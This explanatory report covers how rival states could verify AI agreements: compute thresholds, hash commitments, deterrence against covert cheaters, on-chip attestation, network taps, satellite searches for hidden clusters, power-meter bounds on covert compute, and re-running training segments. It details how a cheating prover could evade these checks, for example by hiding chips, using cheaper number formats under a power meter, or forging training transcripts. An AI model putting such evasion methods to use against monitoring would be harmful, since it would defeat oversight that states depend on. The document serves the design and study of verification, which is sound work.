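# Verifying AI compute and model behaviour through several independent monitors

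## What is verified, by whom, and the problem of trust

In AI verification, outsiders check what a developer or a state claims about its AI systems and the computing behind them. These claims can cover how much computing went into a model, which tests it passed, and whether the model customers use is still the one its developer declared. If everyone trusted one inspector, that inspector could examine everything and report the results. Verification is difficult mostly where no such inspector exists.

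Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to declare every AI training run above a certain size. A offers to send inspectors into B's data centres, but B refuses because inspectors who see enough to judge a training run may also see enough to copy it. B offers instead to install monitoring chips that log what its machines do. A refuses because B's engineers designed the chips and could have built in a way to falsify the log. They consider inspectors from a third country, but each side suspects that country of favouring the other. Neither state can tell whether the other is keeping the agreement. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

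The case is hypothetical but realistic. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, as saying of possible Chinese commitments that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Days later, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this, so outsiders have no text to check compliance against. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a much broader agreement, under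 which Washington and Beijing would lead a group of states that caps the size of training runs. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust each other.

### What outsiders can count

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its data. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a customer's question. Both run on AI chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel and which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, as MIRI's *Summary* of verification mechanisms points out, so an operator's statement that a data centre does only inference needs checking.

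The usual measure of a training run is its number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Suppose A and B set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second that reaches 40 per cent of that in practice does 4 × 10^14. Fifty thousand such chips do 2 × 10^19 a second and reach the threshold after five million seconds, or about 58 days. Someone who knows how many chips a site holds, how fast they are and how long they ran can therefore calculate an upper limit on what the site has computed, without seeing its code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives further reasons for measuring computing rather than data or algorithms: chips are physical and hard to copy, large sites are easy to detect, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

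In computer science, the prover is the party whose claims are tested, and a verifier is a party that tests them. In verification between states, the prover is usually a government together with the companies on its territory. A and B are each both prover and verifier.

A prover can use a commitment to promise something about a record without handing it over. The prover runs the record through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can find a second file with the same string in any practical amount of time. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. If a company in B hashes its training log every night and sends A the string, A learns nothing about the log. (For short or guessable records, the company adds a random number before hashing, since A could otherwise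 try likely contents until one matched.) Half a year later, A can ask for the log of 3 March, in a setting that both accept, hash it and compare the strings, which will differ if even one character has changed. This check can't detect a log that was already false when the company hashed it.

Verifiers also face drift, which is an undeclared change in a model, its serving set-up, its behaviour or its operator's use of computing after a check that was accurate when made.

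### Four tasks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four tasks. With B as the prover, they come out like this:

1. Check that declared models and outputs came about as claimed. B declares a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP that produced a weather model. A has to establish that this run produced this model, and that the same chip-hours did not go into something else.
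2. Check that they have the required properties. If the agreement also forbids models that give serious help with weapons, A needs a test result for the model, and B may have declared everything honestly and still fail.
3. Account for the use of known data centres. B's declared runs explain 60 per cent of what its 50,000 chips could have done in a year. The rest may be idle time and repairs, or it may be covert compute, meaning computation that B ran and did not declare.
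4. Find hidden ones. B may own chips it has never mentioned, in a building of their own, in a corner of a known data centre, or scattered over many small sites.

If every declared use complies and no undeclared use exists, then all use complies, so the four tasks together are enough to verify the claim for large-scale computing. Baker and colleagues define this as the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. A small model, or a frontier model running for a handful of users, can use less computing than that and so fall outside what the tasks cover.

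A prover, B, who wants to break the rules has to beat only one of the four checks and will choose the weakest. Suppose the verifier, A, would notice a false declaration 95 per cent of the time, a forbidden property 90 per cent, unexplained hours at a known site 80 per cent and a hidden site 20 per cent. A then has about a 20 per cent chance of catching B if B is careful. Baker and colleagues add that B could also spread a violation over several tasks, with each part too small to notice. They propose a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each task at half the overall threshold.

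Several kinds of evidence can be used for each verification task, and Baker and colleagues group them into six layers, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. The researchers leave open which organisations should do the checking.

### Channels, monitors and authorities

Redundancy in such a scheme can take at least three forms: several channels, several monitors or several authorities. Having one form does not guarantee the others. A channel is a route by which evidence reaches a verifier, such as a power meter, a network tap (a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable), an employee's report or the public interface through which customers use a model. A monitor is a person, device or organisation that reads a channel and reports on it. An authority is a verifier that decides whether the reports amount to a violation, and others act on its decision.

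| Arrangement for checking B | Channels | Monitors | Authorities | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency collects meter readings, tap data and staff reports, and its one laboratory analyses them all | 3 | 1 | 1 | B bribes the head of the laboratory |
| Five laboratories analyse the same meter's readings for one agency | 1 | 5 | 1 | The meter reads low |
| A and a third state, C, receive the reports of one joint team on all three channels, and each judges for itself | 3 | 1 | 2 | The team makes a mistake |
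| A and C each read all three channels with their own staff, and each judges for itself | 3 | 2 | 2 | A and C reach opposite verdicts |

*Beyond Training* (2026) makes a related distinction between monitoring, which gives a regulator an account of what happened, and verification, which establishes that the account is true. If five laboratories base their accounts on the same faulty meter, their agreement adds very little evidence that those accounts are true.

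*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A passive optical splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier lets the prover read the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving on that fibre. Two parties who distrust each other can therefore read the same evidence without relying on a processor that both must trust. But both depend on a single channel, and neither would detect results that left the building by an untapped route, so the design assumes separate physical monitoring of the site.

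### The covert adversary

The amount of detection a verifier needs depends on the kind of cheater it expects. Cryptographers traditionally worked with two kinds of dishonest party. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where institutions often cannot risk the embarrassment. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same model for agreements between rival nations to restrain AI development.

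The definition includes a deterrence factor ε, the minimum probability that an attempt to cheat is detected. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, one party prepares two copies of an encrypted program, and the other picks one at random to inspect. A party that tampers with one copy is caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε rises to 9/10. Cheating can still succeed, because the tampered copy stays closed one time in ten.

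*SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic security models, compares the covert adversary to a player whose payoff includes a punishment. Deterrence holds when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the gain from cheating.

Suppose a covert training run is worth 10 billion dollars to B (G) and exposure would cost it 40 billion in sanctions and lost trade (C). If B keeps the gain even when caught, it breaks even when the probability of detection (p) is 10/40, or 25 per cent. Cheating is profitable if A catches 20 per cent of such runs, because the expected penalty is only 8 billion, but not if A catches 30 per cent, which raises the penalty to 12 billion. If exposure comes early enough to wipe out the gain, B expects to lose by cheating when p × C > (1 − p) × G, and the break-even point falls to 10/50, or 20 per cent.

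A 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter B, and A can reach it with few checks if B falsifies records it has declared. Cankaya and colleagues give the chance that k random checks catch a prover who has falsified a fraction f of its records as 1 − (1 − f)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 288 checks give a 25 per cent chance of catching B, and 3,200 give 96 per cent. But random checks cover only declared records, so B would cheat at its hidden site instead, where A's chance of detection is 20 per cent and the expected penalty is less than the gain.

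False alarms raise the detection rate needed for deterrence. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol accuse only parties that did cheat, which no power meter or informant can guarantee. If an honest B would be falsely accused with probability q, and would lose C just as a cheating B would, then B expects to lose q × C even when honest, and deterrence requires (p − q) × C > G. With q at 10 per cent, A needs a detection rate above 35 per cent.

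C is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and it depends partly on whether anyone else believes A. The survey *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a stronger form of covert security, called public verifiability, in which honest parties who detect cheating can also produce a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check, without exposing their own private data. Without such a certificate, A can only accuse B, and third states may keep trading with B.

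The cost of being caught also depends on how much time remains to punish the defector. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and finds that verification therefore deters less cheating as they come to believe AGI is near. If B expected to lose only 12 billion, A would need a detection rate above 83 per cent, and below 10 billion no rate would be enough. In RAND's model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating even without monitors, but it does not stop a state that simply wants to reach AGI first. Not every adversary weighs the consequences, and *SoK* faults one related framework for leaving out irrational attackers, whose motives the defender may not know.

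### The case for and against a single authority

The simplest arrangement for A and B would be one agency that reads every channel and gives one verdict. It could hold both states to the same standard, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects an internationally accepted approach to provide a common source of information and basis for risk thresholds. A single verdict also settles when a penalty is due, whereas with two authorities B could dispute a finding if just one of them took its side.

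The first objection is espionage, because the declarations that Baker and colleagues have in mind would include model weights, training data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that states fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. Harack also points out that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can read a checking program in advance and confirm that it passes on only the result. The second objection is that an agency with the only verdict is an obvious target for capture. A state that supplies its staff, equipment or budget might obtain a clean report on itself or a damaging one on its rival, and no other verifier could contradict it. The third is that some verification hardware can block forbidden work as well as detect it, so whoever controls that hardware could stop lawful work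 too. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

Nuclear arms control offers precedents for both third-party and mutual verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies multilateral commitments as a third party, but it refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, rather than punishing them itself. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. For mutual verification of AI, RAND argues that a state cannot prove compliance to a rival unless it has made its AI industry transparent to its own government.

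*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Harack describes one way to combine institutions with technology, a neutral data centre that both states oversee, with no authority above them. The state being checked brings its records there, the records are compared with its earlier commitments to confirm that they are the originals, and only the test results leave the building. Hardware that reports on its own use is also attractive because it is hard to find a third party that everyone trusts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the most optimistic experts think hardware good enough to use between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while others think it is impossible.

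## Channels of evidence about computing

If A and B sign their agreement, evidence about B's computing can come from B's chips, from devices that the two sides install around them, or from people who know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues sort these sources into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four tasks: checking declared work, testing its properties, accounting for known data centres and finding hidden ones. One layer can therefore contain several channels. The network-tap layer, for example, includes the taps, separate chips on which A runs its tests, and a system for tracking AI chips from the factory.

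| Layer | Evidence it gives | Whose hardware or people it passes through | Readiness | Tasks it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records of the code, data and model that a chip ran | The prover's AI chips and the companies that designed and made them | Parts are on sale; versions fit for rivals need research | 1, 2 and 3; also 4 if chips refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips, servers or racks | Devices that both sides have inspected, on the prover's cables | Needs research; the strongest taps need redesigned equipment | 1 and 3; test chips add 2, chip tracking adds 4 |
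| Analogue sensors | Power draw, temperature, electromagnetic emissions | Sensors that both sides have inspected, and trusted computers for the analysis | Coarse power metering works now; precise accounting needs research | 3; re-running declared work adds 1, test chips add 2, chip tracking adds 4 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports of violations | The prover's staff and suppliers | Could start soon; effect unclear | All four |
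| Interviews | Admissions and inconsistent answers | The prover's staff and the verifier's interviewers | Could start soon; effect unclear | All four |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, material from computer intrusions | The verifying state's own agencies | In use now; effect unclear | All four |

### Security features inside the chip

Most on-chip proposals build on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved low-level software. That software can make the chip record its work and sign the record with a private key that the chip's owner cannot read. This process, called attestation, lets anyone with the matching public key check that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. Such a signed record, or certificate, might state that a certain model came from certain code and data, and Baker and colleagues think a full set of certificates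 could serve the first three tasks. For the third task, the software must also stop B from deleting a certificate or never issuing one, because a chip with a missing certificate would otherwise look idle.

Confidential Computing, a related feature, lets two parties combine secrets without showing them to each other. Suppose A wants to test B's model with questions that B must not see in advance. Both first read and approve the testing program. B then encrypts the model and A encrypts the questions, so only this program on this chip can open them. The chip runs the test, signs the score and releases nothing else. The UK AI Security Institute has used versions of the technology in a pilot with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

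Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial secure hardware. Improving it is difficult because the same chip does the AI work and the checking, so a safer design may be slower or reach the market later. Manufacturers usually can't fix a circuit flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A signed record also doesn't remove A's original objection to chips that B's engineers designed.

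Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100's protections were meant for companies sharing a cloud and do little against someone who holds the chip and can attack it physically. Ansari also reported that, as of April 2026, confidential computing on such chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, whereas a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands.

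A design called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, moves the checking to a second processor. This "guarantee processor" shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and reads every instruction and data transfer that goes in or out. It can count operations, record fingerprints of the training data and sign the results. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. Its designers are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years.

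FlexHEG concentrates the defence in one enclosure, which is easier to harden but can be defeated by one successful attack. An alternative spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that these blocks are too small to hold the protections that payment cards have against attackers who measure a chip's power use. The cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters already in H100s. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters were designed for debugging and the chip's low-level software can access them.

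For a treaty, Ansari argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than hardware nobody can tamper with. A state with a specialised laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but doing so to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for traces. The more serious threat from a state is a back door added during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

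### Devices and people outside the chip

Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems. A and B can buy them from suppliers that both accept, take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions, and fit them to existing data centres. But the evidence is less direct, because someone has to infer what the chips did from traffic or physical measurements.

Taps capture less the further they sit from the chips. A tap between individual chips would capture the most, but the equipment that carries this traffic is proprietary and sometimes shares a package with the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. The traffic must also be unencrypted, or B must share the key, which could weaken B's security.

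Sensors involve a trade-off between precision and cost. Using one for every AI chip would mean making and installing millions of them, since NVIDIA alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Using one per rack would be much cheaper but leave a wider margin of error, and Baker and colleagues warn that small-scale use of a powerful model could fall within that margin.

The three personnel layers need little new technology. They rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people, and OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. A whistleblower programme could show employees some of what their company has declared and give them regular in-person meetings with the verifier, which would make it harder for the company to silence them. Interviews can also expose people who try to keep the secret but contradict one another.

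But B could confine a violation to a small, closely watched group. If AI systems did more of the engineering, fewer people would need to know about the violation, although somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

Unlike the other layers, national intelligence does not require the cooperation of the state being monitored. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. States with weaker agencies might rely on the United States and China to monitor each other, since both have strong reasons to do so. However, a state that detects a violation this way may be unable to show outsiders how it knows what it claims.

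### What "largely independent" means

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent" because each, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, and each has its own assumptions and weak points. For example, if B found a way round secure boot, the taps would still record traffic. The claim is about how the layers are designed, and it comes without an estimate of how often two of them would fail together.

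Some parts overlap. The tap and sensor layers would both need trusted chips for tests and some way of locating AI chips. Whistleblowers and interviewees come from the same workforce. Chips that refuse forbidden work could serve the fourth task, but only after someone has found the chip factories and the older clusters without such chips, probably with satellites, informants and intelligence. Baker and colleagues therefore describe this mechanism as only partly redundant.

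The layers can also strengthen one another. Altering a chip's design requires engineers, any of whom might disclose the change. An expert interviewed for the RAND study, who had worked in chip manufacturing, said that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

Verification could eventually have all six layers, but not all of them work today. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a prover could probably circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research had made substantial progress. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering, FlexHEG and governance-grade attestation as needing research. If A and B signed tomorrow, they would have mostly human sources and some coarse measurements.

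### Which methods are ready, and at what scale they fail

Two feasibility taxonomies from 2026 disagree about the weakest point, largely because they measure different things. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections are deployable. Chip registries are near-term, as is software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from known servers. A scheme in which several governments must each sign before a training run can start is speculative.

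The mechanisms a treaty needs most are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even for mechanisms rated "deployable", the evidence can have gaps. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their work. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power alone.

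In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight sets of proposals by how small a facility can be before each method fails. They divide the work into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They consider the first task manageable even with imperfect technology, because inspectors who remain in doubt can have a site's power cut. They expect verification to fail first in the search for undeclared chips.

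Koopmanschap and Barten's optimism about monitored sites depends on B letting someone switch off its data centres. They leave aside political obstacles and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which are the main difficulties for A and B. Their point about hidden sites still holds, because even a perfect meter on every chip A knows about gives A no information about chips it doesn't know about.

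### The search for hidden chips

The search for a hidden cluster can start with sales records. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

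Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Building permits, suppliers' records and informants could reveal more locations.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because the supply chain is narrow. Besides TSMC, only three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML sells the lithography machines used to make the chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the verifier would have to search for hidden stocks of chips only once, when the agreement began.

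Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One image classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Electricity records are also ambiguous, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw a steady load day and night, as data centres do.

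All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, no one can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be hard to conceal. They note that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis by an outside researcher, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Whether 10,000 chips is good enough depends on the rule. At the speed assumed earlier for A and B's chips, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 1,000 would take almost eight years. Satellites would therefore be useful for enforcing that threshold against an operator who made no effort to hide. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. 1,000 chips would reach that cap in 29 days, and the 100 chips in their container would reach it in 290 days. To enforce the lower cap, a verifier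 would have to depend much more on chip tracking and informants.

### How much a power meter can exclude

At sites that A does know about, a power meter looks like a simple way to limit covert compute. Every operation uses energy, the meter can sit outside the building's computers, and B can't hide work from it by altering software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how tight the limit is. They start from this equation:

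power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the energy the machine uses for anything other than computing, such as leakage in the circuits or cooling. A could calculate the number of operations from the equation if the energy per operation were constant, but it varies with how many bits the chip uses for each number, which values it multiplies, where in memory they lie, and the supply voltage. B controls all four of these factors, and the meter doesn't measure them.

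Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI, on an NVIDIA A100 chip in 60 combinations of number format, memory location and input values. Each operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the combination. If a meter records 195 joules, the chip may have done anywhere from 10 trillion to 248 trillion operations. Format mattered most, changing the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Input values changed it by a factor of nearly two, and memory location by 4 per cent.

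To measure the resulting gap, the researchers define β as the largest amount of covert compute that the power reading cannot exclude, divided by the number of operations the machine could do in the same period in its declared format. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work ran, which A would have to check by other means. β can exceed 1, because covert work may use a faster format than the declared work.

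Energy sets one limit on β. A has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, including the most expensive version of that work with the highest overhead. If B's declared work actually cost less, the difference could have powered covert operations. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. The energy limit is then s × h + b, where:

- s is the uncertainty in the energy cost of a declared operation, divided by the cost of the cheapest covert operation.
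- b is the uncertainty in overhead power, divided by the power that the cheapest covert operations would draw at the declared format's peak speed.

The other limit is time. Covert work must fit into the fraction of the period that declared work leaves free, 1 − h. If the covert format runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the limit is γ × (1 − h).

More declared work gives more cover in the energy reading but leaves less free time. The worst case for A, written β*, lies where the two limits meet. Setting s × h + b equal to γ × (1 − h) gives h = (γ − b) / (s + γ), and putting this back into either limit gives

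β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

In the main case, declared work uses a 16-bit format and covert work an 8-bit one. Each declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and covert operations use as little as 0.51, so s is 1.09 / 0.51, or 2.14. Overhead varied by 41.2 watts. The chip's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations a second, and covert operations at that rate would draw 159 watts, so b is 41.2 / 159, or 0.26. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so γ is 2. The formula gives 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2), or 1.16, with declared work taking up 42 per cent of capacity.

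Over an hour, the uncertainty in the energy used by the declared work is about 515 kilojoules, and the uncertainty in overhead adds 148 kilojoules. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the combined energy is enough for 1.3 × 10^18 covert operations, which is more than the 1.12 × 10^18 operations the machine can perform in the declared format in an hour.

This calculation assumes the value most favourable to a cheater for every quantity at once, which may be impossible in a real run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of runs on a second A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used the same total energy, but only one included covert work. The covert work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity, while the formula allows 0.72 at that level of declared work. On the measured ranges, the true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

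### What other evidence adds

The researchers then worked out how far further information would lower the bound. Each row below keeps everything in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β* | Where the improvement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Power reading and a check of the declared number format | 1.16 | Evidence |
| Cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | Evidence, plus an assumed difference between the two sides' hardware |
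| Covert work costs at least as much as two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 | Assumption about the cheater |
| The chip was too busy to reach its lowest idle power | 0.059 | Assumption about the state of the cheater's chip |

Re-running works because A can measure how much energy the declared work uses on its own hardware, and no longer has to allow for the full range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Some uncertainty remains because no two machines are identical. Kimpson and colleagues assume it is 0.05 picojoules, which reduces s from 2.14 to 0.10. When they repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed within 2 to 3 per cent, but they haven't tested other models. With an uncertainty of 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for hardware from different makers, β* would be about 0.54.

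The figure of 0.34 also holds only if A knows B's clock speed. A chip raises its voltage when its clock runs faster, and the energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage. A voltage swing of 10 per cent either way therefore changes the energy by a factor of (1.1 / 0.9)², or about 1.5. If A re-runs the work at one speed and B may have used another, A must allow for that whole range, and β* stays at about 1. B's chips could attest their own clock speed, the data centre could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up from electromagnetic emissions. None of these methods is ready for use, so at present re-running the work adds little to the evidence from a power meter.

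The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends instead on assuming that covert operations use more energy. The covert operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing. For a more realistic figure, the researchers ran part of a small language model on real text and found that each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much. If B's covert work uses that much energy, the same spare energy allows about a fifth as many operations. But A has no channel for learning what the covert work was, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful work uses this much energy.

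The last row concerns overhead. A chip that works through the whole period can't draw as little power as a cold one, which cuts the width of the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. A trusted instrument that measured overhead directly would cut it to about 8.5 watts. If A had that instrument, re-ran the declared work and knew the clock speed, but assumed nothing about the covert work, the formula would give a β* of about 0.14, which is a fairer measure of what evidence could achieve than 0.059.

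Even a bound of 0.059 may be too loose for an agreement about training runs. At peak speed, B's 50,000 chips could do about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a year, and 5.9 per cent of that is 9 × 10^25, almost enough for one run at A and B's threshold. A bound of 0.34 would allow five. These figures apply the fraction for one A100 to a whole data centre. Kimpson and colleagues have no bound for a whole facility, partly because an operator can divide declared work among its machines in many ways.

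The measurements are also limited to one chip model in one cluster. The energy readings come from a counter inside the chip, and NVIDIA has not published its accuracy for this model. An external meter would also pick up cooling and power supply losses, which would widen the uncertainty. The researchers could not control the clock speed, which varied by only about 3 per cent during the main experiment. An operator could vary it more, so 1.16 may be too low. If a wider range of clock speeds raised the highest energy figure for declared work by half, the formula would give about 1.45. The analysis uses only total energy, though, and the pattern of power use over time might reveal more.

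A second power meter would not lower any of these numbers, because the calculation already assumes that the first one is perfect. It would help if the first meter were broken or B had tampered with it. A clock sensor would remove an ambiguity that any number of power meters would share, and it would make re-running worthwhile. β* is about 1 with re-running alone and 0.34 with re-running and a clock sensor. If A already has a power meter it trusts and can afford one more instrument, it should develop the clock sensor.

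## Checking declared work by running it again

Kimpson and colleagues assume in their power calculations that B's declared work really ran. A can test this by recomputation, which means running some of the work again and comparing the result with the one B recorded. This works for both training and inference, but inference is easier because repeating an answer to a customer takes little computing. A training run takes weeks on thousands of chips, so A can repeat only parts of it.

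### Re-running training in segments

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the chips process a batch of data, measure the model's error, called the loss, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Every so often the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The checkpoints, the data in the order in which the model saw it, and the settings together make up what Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls a training transcript. With a transcript, A could check B's weather model like this:

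1. Before training, B hashes its code, settings and data and gives A the strings. During training it does the same with each checkpoint.
2. After training, A picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints.
3. B supplies the code, data and both checkpoints for each chosen segment, in a place that both sides accept, and A confirms that they match the strings.
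4. A loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the same data in the same order, and arrives at its own version of the later checkpoint.
5. A measures the distance between the two versions and divides it by roughly how far the weights moved during the segment. The segment passes if the result is below an agreed tolerance.

Suppose the run took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has 1,000 equal segments. Re-running ten of them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would keep 1,000 chips busy for 58 days at the speed assumed earlier. Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that routinely re-ran everything would need as much computing as all the developers it audits. A cryptographic proof of training would spare A the re-run, but it is far slower still. *Optimistic Verifiable Training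 by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites a system that needed 22 minutes for a single batch of 16 inputs to an image model.

A transcript might pass and still describe a run that B's chips didn't perform. To tie the transcript to the chips, Shavit's design has software built into each chip hash the part of the model in its memory at random moments. Inspectors later collect these hashes from a sample of chips, and B has to produce a transcript that leads to exactly the weights that were hashed. This brings back the problem of trusting B's chips, although Shavit expects inspectors to find traces of tampering on the chips they sample.

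### From ownership disputes to treaties

Researchers first developed the method to settle who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) addresses the case of a thief who copies a finished model and claims to have trained it. The real owner has the training checkpoints, which the thief would have to forge. The scheme is supposed to make forging them take at least as much computation as honest training, so that the thief gains nothing.

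*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows that false training histories can pass verification under a range of settings, with a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. The paper traces the problem partly to the verifier's tolerance for error, since a false history can pass if its errors are small enough to look like noise. To save work, the verifier also checked only the segments with the largest weight changes, on the theory that forgeries contain big jumps. A forger who knew this rule could influence which segments it checked. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

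B is also a more difficult opponent than a thief. Shavit notes that a state that has broken a treaty has the true transcript and can use it to make a false one, and that it might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to conceal the run. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes instead that cheats are rational and want to save money. That assumption suits cryptocurrency miners, for whom the paper was written, and perhaps cloud companies that bill for work they skipped, but not a government for which the forbidden model is worth billions.

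Choi and colleagues designed their tests for an opponent like B. One test relies on a model doing slightly better on data it has just seen. If B trained on segment 7, the checkpoint at the end of that segment should have an unusually low loss on the segment's data compared with data kept out of training. This advantage fades over later segments. An invented checkpoint lacks this pattern. A can check for the pattern by running the model on a small sample of the data, without retraining.

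They tried this on a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters (the model's weights). They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. A sample of 1 per cent of the data was enough to expose artificial checkpoints. Models of up to a billion parameters showed the same pattern, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The researchers estimate that the new tests use 1.3 per cent as much computing as training, so A can apply them to every segment and keep the computing-heavy re-runs for suspicious ones.

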